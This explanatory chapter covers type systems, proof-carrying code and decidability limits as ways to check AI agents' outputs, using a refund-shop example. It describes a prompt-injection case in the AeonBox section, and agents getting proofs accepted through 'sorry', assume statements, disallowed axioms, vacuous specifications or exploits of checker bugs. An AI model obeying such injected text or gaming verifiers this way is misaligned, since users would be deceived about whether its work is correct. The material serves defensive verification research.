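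Ben now gets $60 once, even though two agents handled his complaint. But suppose Ana also reports her broken lamp twice, by email and on the website. Two agents each refund $50 on order 7. The total equals the $100 she paid, so the CHECK accepts both refunds. Running the transactions one after the other makes no difference. Even if the second agent sees the first refund, that refund could be for the other lamp, because the order contained two. The refunds have different identifiers, so the payment service makes both payments, and Ana receives $100 for one broken lamp.

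## Refinement types: attaching conditions to values

The shop's database rejects a refund that would take an order's total refunds above what the customer paid, but only when a program tries to write it. Before the program runs, a type checker can use refinement types to find code that could produce such a refund.

A refinement type is an ordinary type with a condition attached. Rondon, Kawaguchi and Jhala, in *Liquid Types* (2008), use the example of a whole number between 1 and 99, written {ν : int | 1 ≤ ν ∧ ν ≤ 99}. An ordinary type checker can establish that a variable holds a whole number, but not that the number lies in this range. The condition can also mention other values in the program. If a customer has paid p for an order and the shop has already refunded r, a permissible refund has the type

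{a : Money | 0 < a ≤ p − r}

where Money is an amount in dollars. Once the shop has refunded $60 of the $100 that Ben paid for order 9, this type contains only amounts up to $40.

### How a solver checks the condition

Suppose the shop's refund function takes an amount of this type and returns the order's new refund total, r + a. The shop declares that the new total is never more than p. To accept the function, the type checker must show that

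if 0 < a and a ≤ p − r, then r + a ≤ p

Adding r to both sides of a ≤ p − r proves this. The type checker leaves the proof to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. It asks the solver for values with 0 < a, a ≤ p − r and r + a > p. No such values exist, so the declaration holds for every order and every amount. (The condition 0 < a plays no part in the proof. It rules out zero and negative refunds.)

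If a programmer forgets about earlier refunds and writes the type as 0 < a ≤ p, the solver finds a counterexample, such as p = 100, r = 60 and a = 60. The new total would be $120, so the type checker rejects the function.

The same method determines whether a program can use a value of one refinement type where it requires another. *Lava* (Rothgang, Peyrot and colleagues, 2026) allows this if the first type's condition implies the second's. Every number greater than 5 is greater than 0, so a function that requires a positive divisor accepts a number whose type requires it to be greater than 5. A function that prints any positive amount in an email also accepts a refund amount without another test.

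### Liquid types and dependent types

If programmers could attach any condition to a type, type checking would be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could always stop with the correct answer. Liquid types are refinement types with restrictions that avoid this. In Rondon and colleagues' system, a program must first pass an ordinary type checker. The system then accepts that one condition implies another only if the implication is valid when translated into a decidable logic. For functions and conditional expressions, it considers only conditions that join simple templates with "and". The programmer supplies the templates, such as 0 ≤ ν or ? ≤ ν, where ν is the value itself and ? can be any variable in the program.

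With a limited set of templates, the system can also infer many types. For example, a function that returns the larger of x and y returns x if x > y and y otherwise. The conditions x ≤ ν and y ≤ ν hold in both cases, so the system adds them to the type of the result. On a set of programs that read from arrays, this inference reduced the annotations programmers had to write from 31% of the program text to less than 1%. It also exposed an insufficient safety check in a function from an open-source library.

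With these restrictions, the check is sound, but it rejects some safe programs. The limits depend on the arithmetic. *Practical Range Refinement Types with Inference* (Aebi and Furia, 2026) describes a system for ranges of whole numbers. If a program only adds, subtracts and compares variables, the problems passed to the solver are decidable, although the hardest ones can take a very long time. General integer arithmetic, which includes multiplying one variable by another, is undecidable. The refund condition needs only subtraction and comparison. A rule that the amount must equal the number of broken items times their price would be harder to reason about in general, even though a program can easily evaluate it for one refund.

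Full dependent types remove these restrictions. A type can express far more complex properties, but somebody may have to write a proof that a value has them. In the proof assistant Rocq, for example, a value of the type "whole number greater than 5" is a number paired with a proof that it is greater than 5.

Explicit proofs also reduce how much software users have to trust. Liquid Haskell, a widely studied implementation of liquid types, relies on the Haskell compiler, its own type checker and an SMT solver, and an error in any of them could let a bad program through. Rothgang and colleagues translate Liquid Haskell programs into Rocq, which checks the proofs again. An automatic procedure found all the proofs for their eight test programs, and a person can intervene when it fails.

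### Testing a model's answer on entry

A type checker examines code before it runs, but the assistant's answer arrives while the program is running. The answer could be any amount, so the type checker can't prove that it is at most p − r.

Any input from outside the program raises the same problem. Fonseca's *AeonBox* gives the example of a division function that requires a nonzero divisor. The type checker rejects a program that passes this function a number typed in by a user, because the number might be zero. It accepts the program if the division happens only after a check that the number isn't zero.

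The shop can treat the assistant's answer in the same way:

```
if 0 < a and a <= p - r
then refund(order, a)
else ask_employee(order, a)
```

The second line runs only if the test succeeds, so the type checker can give `a` the refined type there. Functions that later record, pay or report the refund can require this type without repeating the test.

The test itself takes two comparisons and no solver, and a programmer could write it without refinement types. With the type, though, nobody can forget the test. If the shop later adds a page for refund requests and its code passes an untested amount to the refund function, the program won't compile. But the proof covers only the values of p and r that the program read. Another agent may change r before the write, so the shop keeps its database CHECK.

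Hybrid checking also combines proofs with tests at run time. When Rondon and colleagues' system can't prove a condition, it can insert a test instead. Aebi and Furia let the programmer request a test by writing "!!" after a value. The type checker then assumes that the condition holds, and the program tests it during the run. The condition may hold in every run, in which case a better solver or another annotation could make the test unnecessary. The test on the assistant's answer would still be needed even with a better solver, because the assistant can propose too much.

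Contracts add a way to assign responsibility. A contract is a condition that a program tests when a value passes from one component to another, and if the test fails, the error identifies the component at fault. If the assistant requests $150 for order 7, the assistant is at fault, because the caller has to supply a permissible amount. If the refund function receives a valid $50 and returns a total above p, the function is at fault. A type checker can rule out the second failure in advance, as the proof above does. The first can still happen, and the shop should send it to an employee who can read the email, because a programmer would find nothing to fix in the function. The error doesn't show why the amount was wrong, since the assistant may have misread the price or copied a figure that Ana demanded.

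### A typed calculus for agents

*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) builds this kind of entry test into a small formal language for describing agents. The language has constructs for calling a model, using a tool, choosing between actions and repeating a loop up to n times. Another construct, the guard, tests a condition on a result. If the result passes, it gets a refinement type with that condition. If it fails, the program stops with an error.

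Liu proves that a well-typed program either produces a value of its declared type or stops at a failed guard. Liu also proves that a loop repeats at most n times, provided that each call to a model or tool finishes. All 42 theorems are checked in Coq, now called Rocq. The proofs assume that every call returns an answer and that a model always gives the same answer to the same input. Real services sometimes time out, and most agents use some randomness. Liu notes that 72% of the configurations that specified a randomness setting kept it at 0.3 or below, but the proofs require it to be zero.

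Liu's measurements mainly concern a different feature, a tool that looks for missing parts in agent configurations. It found at least one missing part in 94.1% of 835 configurations from GitHub. Liu cautions that this doesn't mean the agents were faulty, because the missing part is often in separate program code. In a sample of 50 reported errors, 23 were false alarms of this kind. The experiments include a few guards, such as one that accepted only three-word answers, but they don't measure how many harmful outputs guards would stop. Liu leaves richer types, such as one that guarantees valid JSON, for future work.

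Liu's language treats all model inputs and outputs as text, so the refund condition would have to be a test on text. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) also keeps its types simple. It gives separate types to roles, actions and outcomes such as "approved" or "escalated", but omits the dependent types that would tie actions to particular roles, because its proofs don't need them.

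### Checking tool calls and agent-written programs

Other systems apply conditions directly to tool calls. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a refinement type that admits only calls within the capabilities an agent's skill has declared. The interface would reject any other call before it reaches the host system. Because the model chooses its calls at run time, the interface has to check each one then.

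A solver can also be useful at run time. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a program checks the types of a call's arguments, then uses a solver to determine whether the call is allowed given the agent's earlier calls. *MENTOR* (2026) evaluates conditions on the proposed arguments directly, but uses a solver to check whether any arguments could satisfy all the conditions together. If the shop has already refunded an order in full, p − r is zero, so no amount satisfies 0 < a ≤ 0. A program could detect this before requesting an amount from the assistant.

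Type checking in advance becomes possible again if the model writes a short program instead of a single value. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), an agent writes programs in Haskell, a language whose types show whether a program can affect the outside world. A calculator agent, for example, must write a program whose type is a plain whole number. If the program also contains a system command, its type changes and the type checker rejects it.

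Fonseca extends this idea with liquid types because people stop reading permission requests. Fonseca cites Anthropic's figure that users approve 97% of the requests they see in Claude Code, although most are probably for harmless commands. In AeonBox, an agent has no access to the terminal and can use GitHub only through functions with liquid types. The type of a session records whether the agent has read a private repository, and the function that publishes an issue accepts only a session in which the agent hasn't.

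In Fonseca's example, a user asks for the most urgent issue, and the text of that issue contains an instruction to publish the contents of the largest private repository. The agent writes a program to do so. Reading the repository produces a session marked as tainted, and the program fails the type check because publishing requires an untainted session. The program can't reuse the earlier session either, because its type allows only one use.

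The type checker ensures that each accepted program follows the declared rules, but Fonseca gives no proof for the system as a whole and no measurements of how well it protects an agent. The functions call ordinary Python code, so the guarantee also depends on that code matching its declared type. If a function that reads private data fails to mark the session, the type checker will allow the leak. Fonseca limits the claim to "the boundaries we modeled" and presents AeonBox as a proposal that needs testing in more realistic settings.

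### How difficult programmers find liquid types

In *Refinement-Types Driven Development*, Domínguez and Spiwack (2025) argue that refinement types can help with everyday programming. Their evidence comes from writing parts of a compiler in Liquid Haskell, not from an agent or a language model's output. They used AI only for code completion, which wrote most of one straightforward proof.

The case study concerns variable names. Suppose a function ignores its input x and returns y. If a compiler replaces y with a different variable also named x, the new function wrongly returns its own input. Domínguez and Spiwack gave the replacement code a refinement type that allowed only certain outside variables in the result. Liquid Haskell still accepted a version with this bug because the faulty result contained no outside variables. They prevented the error by adding a second technique, an interface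 that forces the program to check each new name.

They also encountered 18 bugs in the Liquid Haskell tools, one of which prevented the type checker from verifying an important function, so they assumed its type was correct. Checking their larger example took three minutes, though the solver ran for only 11 seconds of that. They conclude that the tools aren't ready for widespread use.

For *Usability Barriers for Liquid Types* (2025), Gamboa, Reese and colleagues observed and interviewed 19 developers, 12 new to Liquid Haskell and 7 experienced with it. They identified nine barriers, including confusing error messages, slow checking and difficult installation. Six of the new users wrote round brackets where the tool required curly ones, and the resulting error message referred to a minus sign and an internal term they had never seen. All seven experienced users had trouble with error messages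 and with proofs that the solver couldn't complete automatically. One recalled a project that took about five hours to check. The study was designed to explore such problems in depth, so its counts don't show how common they are.

Writing the right condition was difficult too. For a function that removed one item from a queue, several new users specified only that the queue became shorter, not that it became exactly one item shorter. This specification was too weak because it also allowed the function to remove two items. An experienced user once accidentally introduced an impossible assumption, which made every check pass because a contradiction implies anything.

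The refund type is much simpler than most of the properties in these studies. One participant reported that coworkers used liquid types mainly for basic conditions on a function's inputs and results, and Gamboa and colleagues see promise in such lightweight uses. A language model could write some of the annotations and proofs, since the type checker would reject an invalid proof, but the checker would still accept a valid proof of a condition that was too weak.

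The shop gives its refund function the refined type and sends any amount that fails the entry test to an employee. Suppose Ana reports one broken lamp, and the assistant proposes $100. She paid $100 for order 7 and has received no refund, so the condition 0 < 100 ≤ 100 − 0 holds, and the shop pays her $50 too much. The shop could tighten the type by limiting the amount to the price of a lamp times the number of broken lamps. The assistant would then have to supply that number from Ana's email, and if it wrote 2, the $100 refund would still pass.

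## Proof-carrying code: the producer proves, the user checks

A solver could check the refund type automatically because the condition needed only subtraction and comparison. Many useful conditions are harder to check. Suppose the shop pays $5 in compensation for each late order and asks the assistant to write a program that makes these payments from the courier's weekly report. The report sometimes lists an order twice, and the shop wants to know in advance that the program will never pay for the same order twice. The database CHECK doesn't help, because two payments of $5 on a $100 order are within the limit. Tests on old reports can't guarantee this for every possible report, so somebody has to prove it.

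In *proof-carrying code*, the producer of a program must supply the proof, and the user only checks it. George Necula and Peter Lee developed the method at Carnegie Mellon University in 1996 and 1997. Their first application was the packet filter, a small program that selects the packets an application needs from the data arriving over a network. Filters run fastest inside the operating system's kernel, where one bad memory access can damage the whole machine.

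### From a program to a condition

The user first publishes a safety policy. In Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*, the policy lists the permitted operations and the condition for each. It also states a precondition, which the user guarantees when the program starts, and a postcondition, which the program must satisfy when it finishes. For example, a filter may read byte i of an n-byte packet only if 0 ≤ i < n, and the kernel guarantees that n is at least 64.

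A program called a verification-condition generator then turns the code and the policy into one logical formula. It starts at the last line and works backwards. The table gives simplified versions of its rules:

| Instruction | What must be true before it |
|---|---|
| return | the postcondition |
| set x to y + 1 | whatever must be true afterwards, with y + 1 in place of x |
| read byte i into x | 0 ≤ i < n, and whatever must be true afterwards, with byte i in place of x |
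| if t, go to line k | if t, whatever must be true before line k; if not t, whatever must be true before the next line |

Take a filter with three lines:

```
1  if n <= 80, go to line 3
2  read byte 80 into x
3  return
```

The packet-filter policy has no postcondition, so line 3 requires nothing. Line 2 requires 80 < n, but because of the check in line 1, this has to hold only if n > 80. The kernel guarantees that n ≥ 64, so the formula for the whole filter is "for every n ≥ 64, if n > 80 then 80 < n", which is easy to prove. If the producer leaves out line 1, the formula becomes "for every n ≥ 64, 80 < n". This is false for a packet of 64 bytes, so no valid proof exists and the kernel rejects the filter.

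The generator can't work backwards through a loop that repeats an unknown number of times, so the producer has to supply a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start of every pass. The formula then also requires that the invariant is true on entry, that each pass preserves it, and that it leads to the postcondition at the end.

The producer proves the formula and attaches the proof to the code. The user generates the formula again from the code it received, which ensures that the proof is about that code. The user then checks each step of the proof against a fixed list of logical rules. Necula wrote the proofs in a language where each formula is a type and a proof of the formula is an expression of that type. Checking a proof is therefore type checking, and a simple checker fits in a couple of pages of code. Necula proved that any program with a valid proof reads only permitted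 memory if the precondition holds when the program starts.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language, which has no safety checks of its own. The kernel checked each filter's proof once, when it loaded the filter. This check took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran without further checks.

They measured the speed on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network. The filters ran about ten times as fast as those in the standard system of the time, which interpreted each instruction and tested each memory access. The filters were also about twice as fast as filters in a type-safe language, and about 25% faster than code with memory tests inserted. One filter had to process 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic, before the time it saved over the standard system matched the time spent checking its proof.

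Because the policy had no postcondition, a filter that picked out the wrong packets would have passed too.

### What the user still has to trust

The kernel doesn't need to know who wrote a filter. If an attacker changes the code, the generator will usually produce a different formula that the old proof doesn't prove. If the attacker changes both the code and the proof so that the check still succeeds, the new code also satisfies the policy. A digital signature gives weaker protection because it only identifies the signer, who may have signed a faulty program.

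The trusted base still contains the policy, the generator, the checker and the processor. A mistake in any of them can let a bad program through with an apparently valid proof. The logical rules are also a risk, because a single false rule could make false formulas provable. Necula chose the ones for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", adding more as the experiments required them.

The method depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A checker only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, whereas a prover has to search for the steps. No algorithm always succeeds at this search for general properties of programs. Necula and Lee's prover took 5 to 10 seconds per filter, thousands of times as long as the check, and sometimes needed a programmer to supply a missing fact about arithmetic. The filters also had no loops, so they needed no loop invariants. Necula considered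 finding invariants the main difficulty in general and doubted that this way of producing proofs would scale to realistic programs.

Linux instead puts the work on the user's side, where the kernel analyses each extension itself without requiring a proof from the producer. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this analysis rejects some safe extensions, which causes significant problems for developers.

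### How well models write verified code

Language models have removed much of this bottleneck. Most of the evidence comes from three languages. Dafny and Verus (for Rust programs) pass their formulas to an SMT solver, and the programmer adds hints such as loop invariants. In Lean, a proof is a complete object, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from the file alone, but nobody can recheck a Verus result outside Verus. Lean is therefore closer to Necula's design.

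Models learned to work with Dafny first. DafnyBench contains 782 programs that need proof hints. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), Claude 3 Opus solved 68% of them when the benchmark came out. By June 2026, *AxDafny* (2026) had reached 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lean was much harder for earlier models. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites a large benchmark on which at least one model solved 82.2% of the Dafny tasks, 44.3% of the Verus tasks and 26.8% of the Lean tasks.

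Progress since then has been fast. *VeriContest*, a set of about a thousand competition problems in Rust, appeared in May 2026. Given the code and its specification, the best model produced a valid Verus proof for about 14% of the problems. In October, Serbanuta and colleagues translated all the problems into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved every one. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

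One of these programs reverses the digits of a number. It repeatedly moves the last digit of the input to the end of the result until no digits remain, so an input of 123 and a result of 0 become 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, then 0 and 321. The proof needs an invariant, and the one Opus 5.5 found is that finishing the reversal from the current pair always gives the right answer. It completed the whole proof in about two minutes. The benchmark's own Verus proof uses essentially the same invariant, but the agent had not seen that proof during the task.

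A better model explains only part of the rise from 14% to 100%. The May test allowed one attempt, whereas the October agents could run Lean as often as they liked and submit up to 40 times. Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 up to ten attempts in Verus at each of the 50 problems with the longest Verus proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 in total, so feedback from the verifier mattered. The Verus proofs had been public since May and the model may have seen them in training, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed.

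Three other benchmarks are harder. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) generates statements about Rust programs translated into Lean. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to write and verify whole projects with many interdependent files. *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) takes verified Rust projects and removes the lemmas, the intermediate results that a longer proof relies on.

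| Benchmark | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Ganguly and colleagues | prove a statement within 30 minutes | 1,054 of 2,000 statements |
| Ye and colleagues | write a project and prove all its specifications | 27 of 43 projects |
| Silva and colleagues | prove a target without its original lemmas | 52 of 60 targets |

The first result probably understates the prover's ability, because some of the generated statements were meant to be false. The same system proved or refuted all 189 tasks in VERINA, an older benchmark of single functions. The third result is less impressive than it looks. For each target, Silva and colleagues also created a series of tasks by removing the original proof bit by bit. They estimate that the best agent could reliably solve only 35% of these tasks. Longer proofs give more tasks, and one target accounts for 894 of the 2,784, so failures on a few long proofs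 have a large effect on that percentage.

The agents' main remaining weakness is proofs that need long chains of lemmas. The best agent proved none of the specifications in Vero's hardest projects. Ye and colleagues found that agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building a shared library of lemmas.

A high acceptance rate can also mean that there was little to prove. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt an earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7 and found that Dafny accepted 99.1% of its programs for HumanEval. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition. The system's prompt gave the expected results as test statements, which Dafny assumes are true during verification and tests only when the program runs. Dafny still checked other properties, such as whether the programs terminate.

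Even a program that meets a real specification can be useless. *AxDafny* produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty problems on another benchmark, but only 6 of those programs passed the original tests after conversion to Python. Another 44 were too slow, and 2 used too much memory. The proofs didn't cover speed or memory use. The conversion to Python may have caused some of the slowness.

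### Mathematical proofs from an untrusted producer

Mathematics gives the clearest example of proof-carrying work by AI. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs exponential time. Many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof.

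On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The theorem implies that no formula or circuit with polynomially many additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity defined for square tables of numbers. Both proofs have Lean versions, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

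A mathematician who distrusts both companies and their models can still rely on these results after reading the theorem and the definitions it uses, confirming that the proof adds no assumptions, and running the checker. The definitions take the place of the safety policy, so if Lean's definition of running time were wrong, a valid proof could prove something other than the intended theorem. That risk is smaller here than in most software because the statements are short and many experts know exactly what they should mean.

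The length of the proof hardly matters to this kind of user. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean code. No person could check that many lines by hand. But a certificate doesn't have to help anyone understand why a theorem is true, and researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of the first.

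### Code completions, tax rules and agents' plans

Several projects apply Necula and Lee's scheme directly to the output of language models. *Proof-Carrying Code Completions* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) describes an early example. The user picks a safety property from a list, such as "no file path contains two dots in a row", and the system adds a matching precondition to every function that handles files. The model must then write Dafny code that provably meets those preconditions.

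In Kamran and colleagues' only case study, GPT-4 had to write a function that adds a file name to the path of a documents folder. Its ordinary Python code accepted the name "../../etc/passwd", which leads out of the folder to a system file. Its first attempt in Dafny passed the verifier because the function required its caller to supply a name without the forbidden pattern, so the calling program still has to test any name that arrives from outside. The researchers also translated the safety properties into preconditions by hand, so that translation is part of the trusted base.

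*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends the scheme from programs to single answers. An authority publishes a rule φ, and the model returns an answer y to the inputs x with a proof that φ(x, y) = 1, meaning that the answer complies with the rule. Before acting on the answer, the user commits the question, rule, answer, proof, checker version and time to a ledger that nobody can alter afterwards. There are working examples for tax calculation, self-driving cars and transparent recommendations.

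The proof is less useful here than it was for packet filters. Avni and colleagues require φ to be decidable, so the user can often just evaluate φ(x, y), as the shop's database does when it compares an order's refunds with its total. A proof about one tax return therefore replaces a single calculation, rather than tests on every future packet as a filter's proof does. Avni and colleagues regard the ledger as their main security contribution, and it lets an auditor later establish what the user relied on, which a direct calculation doesn't. The scheme doesn't cover free prose, mistakes in the published rule or false inputs, so the proof can still be valid if a taxpayer understates their income.

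Erik Meijer wants agents to submit a program and a proof before they can act. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026) explains the idea with a small Lean example. A plan can read a file, delete a file or finish with an answer. The policy has one rule for finishing and another for reading, which counts reading a file as safe if the rest of the plan is safe whatever the file contains. It has no rule for deletion, so no plan that deletes a file can have a valid proof. A separate program, the interpreter, runs only plans that come with a valid proof.

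Because the proof covers every possible content of the file, it covers a file that contains hostile instructions. In Fonseca's AeonBox, the type checker had to establish by itself that a program was safe. Here the model can supply the proof, so a policy can include properties too complex for a checker to prove automatically. Meijer's talk presents a design but no measurements. The interpreter is part of the trusted base, since a faulty one could delete a file when the plan specifies a read. A proof that a plan deletes nothing also doesn't show that it keeps data private.

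### When the checker accepts a bad proof

The simplest way to get a bad proof accepted is to leave it unfinished. In Lean, a programmer can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and in Verus an "assume" statement makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. Both are useful while a proof is in progress. But *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) found that Verus still reports code as verified when it depends on assumptions or on unproved lemmas that the programmer has marked as trusted.

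An agent can also add an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) tested agents on 100 Lean tasks. Claude Code with Opus 5 solved all 100 under the benchmark's own rules, but only 89 when proofs with disallowed axioms were excluded. The user has to trust each extra axiom, though it doesn't necessarily make the theorem false.

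Careful evaluations block these shortcuts. Serbanuta and colleagues allowed only Lean's three standard axioms, required the theorem to match the original byte for byte, and rechecked every proof in a clean copy of the project. Ye and colleagues copied only the agent's permitted edits into a fresh project before grading them.

One disallowed axiom comes from a Lean feature called native_decide, which compiles a calculation, runs it and accepts the result as true, adding the compiler to the trusted base. In September 2026, Trail of Bits described a bug in a function that extracts part of a string. For an extremely large starting position, Lean's definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole string. Combining the two results proved that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and a few lines then used that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. A list of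 the proof's axioms shows that it used native_decide.

Kernel bugs are more serious because the list of axioms may still look normal. The release notes of Lean (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin found in July 2026 with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A hostile program inside a Lean file could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. Users who followed the recommended procedure for untrusted proofs, which uses a tool called Comparator, were safe.

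A second bug that month also affected Comparator. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and without any "sorry". Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. He reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

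A second checker gives only partial protection. According to Lean's release notes, an independent checker, nanoda, did not have the same bug. However, it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. An honest mistake is very unlikely to exploit both bugs, but an agent that searches for any accepted answer might. More independent checkers make such an attack harder, and Lean now runs a public comparison of more than a dozen. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) verifies parts of a Lean checker in Lean itself, and this work has already exposed one soundness bug.

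These faults don't cast much doubt on the mathematical results above, which many experts have examined. They matter more for routine software, where a checker may accept a proof automatically and nobody looks at it again.

Unverified code can undermine the verified code around it. Kim Morrison and Claude Code built lean-zip, a file compression library, in about 660 sessions over two months. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) explains that the library's main theorem guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any input under 1 GiB returns the original data. A later test ran the library on 105 million generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. *who watches the watchers* describes two bugs that the test found elsewhere. One was in the software that runs every Lean program. If a 156-byte ZIP file stated an enormous size, this software could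 reserve only 23 bytes of memory and read far more data into it. The other was in lean-zip's own archive reader, which had no proof. It used the same stated size without checking it, so a crafted file could stop it from working.

### The late-order program

The shop now requires a proof with the late-order program. The shop's policy is a Lean statement that, for every possible courier report, the program pays compensation at most once per order. The assistant writes a loop that keeps a list of paid orders and skips any order already on it. The assistant proves the policy using the invariant that every paid order is on the list and has received exactly one payment. The shop allows only Lean's three standard axioms and checks the proof in a clean copy with two checkers. The shop still has to trust the compiler and the unverified code that reads the report and sends the refunds to the database.

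A UNIQUE constraint could also prevent a second payment, but it might interrupt the program after some customers had received their money. With the proof, the shop knows before the first payment that this can't happen, and it doesn't need a new proof each week.

Suppose, though, that the assistant reverses a comparison, so the program selects orders that arrived on time. It pays Ana $5 for order 7, which came on the promised day, and pays Ben nothing for order 9, which came four days late. No order receives more than one payment, so the proof is valid and both checkers accept it.

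## Which rules a program can enforce exactly

Even among precise rules, only some have an exact check, one that blocks every violation and nothing else. The database can always check whether a refund exceeds what the customer paid. But no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it might pay the same order twice, which is why the shop asked for a proof to accompany its late-order program.

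### Decidability and Rice's theorem

A question is decidable if some algorithm stops with the correct answer for every input. A program can decide whether a text contains the word "refund" by reading to the end, and it can also decide whether a record matches a schema.

The best-known undecidable question is whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, which is called the halting problem. Running the program answers the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year may stop later or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm answers this question correctly for every program.

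Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1951 that the same is true of nearly every question about what programs do. Take the question "Will this program ever issue a refund?" and suppose that some checker always answers it correctly. To find out whether a program Q stops, anyone could then write a new program with two lines:

```
1  simulate Q, without issuing any real refunds
2  issue a refund of $1
```

The new program reaches line 2 and issues a refund if Q stops, but never reaches that line if Q runs forever. The checker's answer about the new program would therefore solve the halting problem for Q, so no such checker can exist.

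The argument works for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For the rule "never pay the same order twice", line 2 would pay order 7 twice, and the new program would break the rule exactly when Q stops. Rice's original theorem was about the results programs return. Amer and colleagues restate it for the actions programs take, because a program can do harm without returning a result.

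Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete". It also doesn't cover whether a program deletes a file within its first 100 steps, which a check can answer by running the program in isolation for 100 steps. The theorem also allows correct answers about particular programs. For example, a program with no payment command makes no payments, and the late-order program came with a valid proof. The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs.

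### When an exact check of outputs exists

Amer and colleagues apply this to language models. They treat a rule as a set of forbidden outputs. For a model that can produce any finite text, given the right prompt and random draws, they prove that an exact check exists if and only if the rule is decidable.

If the rule is decidable, the algorithm that decides it can serve as the check. Conversely, suppose an exact check exists, and its verdict may depend on the prompt as well as the output. To decide whether some text w is forbidden, an algorithm can run the model on every combination of prompt and random draws in turn until the model outputs w, which must happen eventually because the model can output any text. The algorithm then runs the check on that prompt and w. Because the check is exact, this procedure decides the rule, so an undecidable rule cannot have an exact check.

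An undecidable rule has no exact check, or even a nearly exact one. If a check were wrong about only a thousand outputs, a programmer could make it exact by adding a list of those outputs with the correct verdicts. The same fix would work for any finite number of mistakes, so every check for an undecidable rule must be wrong about infinitely many outputs. A sound check blocks infinitely many permitted outputs, and a permissive check lets infinitely many forbidden ones through.

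This limit applies to every method of checking, including a second language model. A check that makes random choices is wrong at least half the time on some output. Building the rule into the generator doesn't remove the limit either. For example, any program that writes only true sentences of arithmetic leaves infinitely many true sentences unwritten.

The table applies the theorem to some rules:

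| What the rule forbids | Decidable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| phrases on a fixed list | yes | a program can search the text |
| false sentences about whole numbers that use only addition | yes | a known algorithm decides whether they are true |
| false sentences about whole numbers that use addition and multiplication | no | Gödel's incompleteness theorem |
| programs that ever perform a harmful action | no | Rice's theorem |
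| messages that would lead a perfectly obedient reader to a harmful action | no | the message could tell the reader to carry out any program |

The reader in the last row follows every instruction exactly and has unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues point out that people aren't like this, so the result isn't a theorem about persuasion.

*Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) had already used Rice's theorem to argue that no program can reliably censor outputs that describe programs. The newer theorem covers every kind of rule and also establishes when an exact check exists.

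### What the theorem leaves open

Real models stop at a length limit, so they can produce only finitely many outputs, and a program could enforce a rule exactly by looking up each output in a list of forbidden ones. That list would be impractical to build, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰ sequences of just ten tokens, and somebody would have to determine which of them to forbid. If the rule is undecidable without a length limit, no algorithm can produce the right list for every limit. A particular system may still have a simple exact check, but a length limit doesn't guarantee one. An exact check can also be too slow to use. Ball, Gluch and colleagues show, under cryptographic assumptions, that efficient filters may not exist even where exact ones do.

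The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error, so it doesn't rule out a check that works well in ordinary use. The check's infinitely many mistakes could all concern texts that the model almost never writes. Suppose a finite set of outputs accounts for 99.9% of what a model writes. A check that accepts the permitted outputs in this set and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted output at most 0.1% of the time. Such a check exists for any rule and any target error rate above zero, although no general algorithm can separate the permitted outputs in the set from the forbidden ones if the rule is undecidable.

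A low average error rate gives less protection against someone who searches for the check's mistakes. Suppose one refund request in a thousand comes from a fraudster who gets a forbidden output past the check half the time, and each success costs the shop $100. The shop loses at least 0.001 × 0.5 × $100, or 5 cents, per request on average, even if the check almost never fails for honest customers. The same calculation also applies to a faulty check of a decidable rule.

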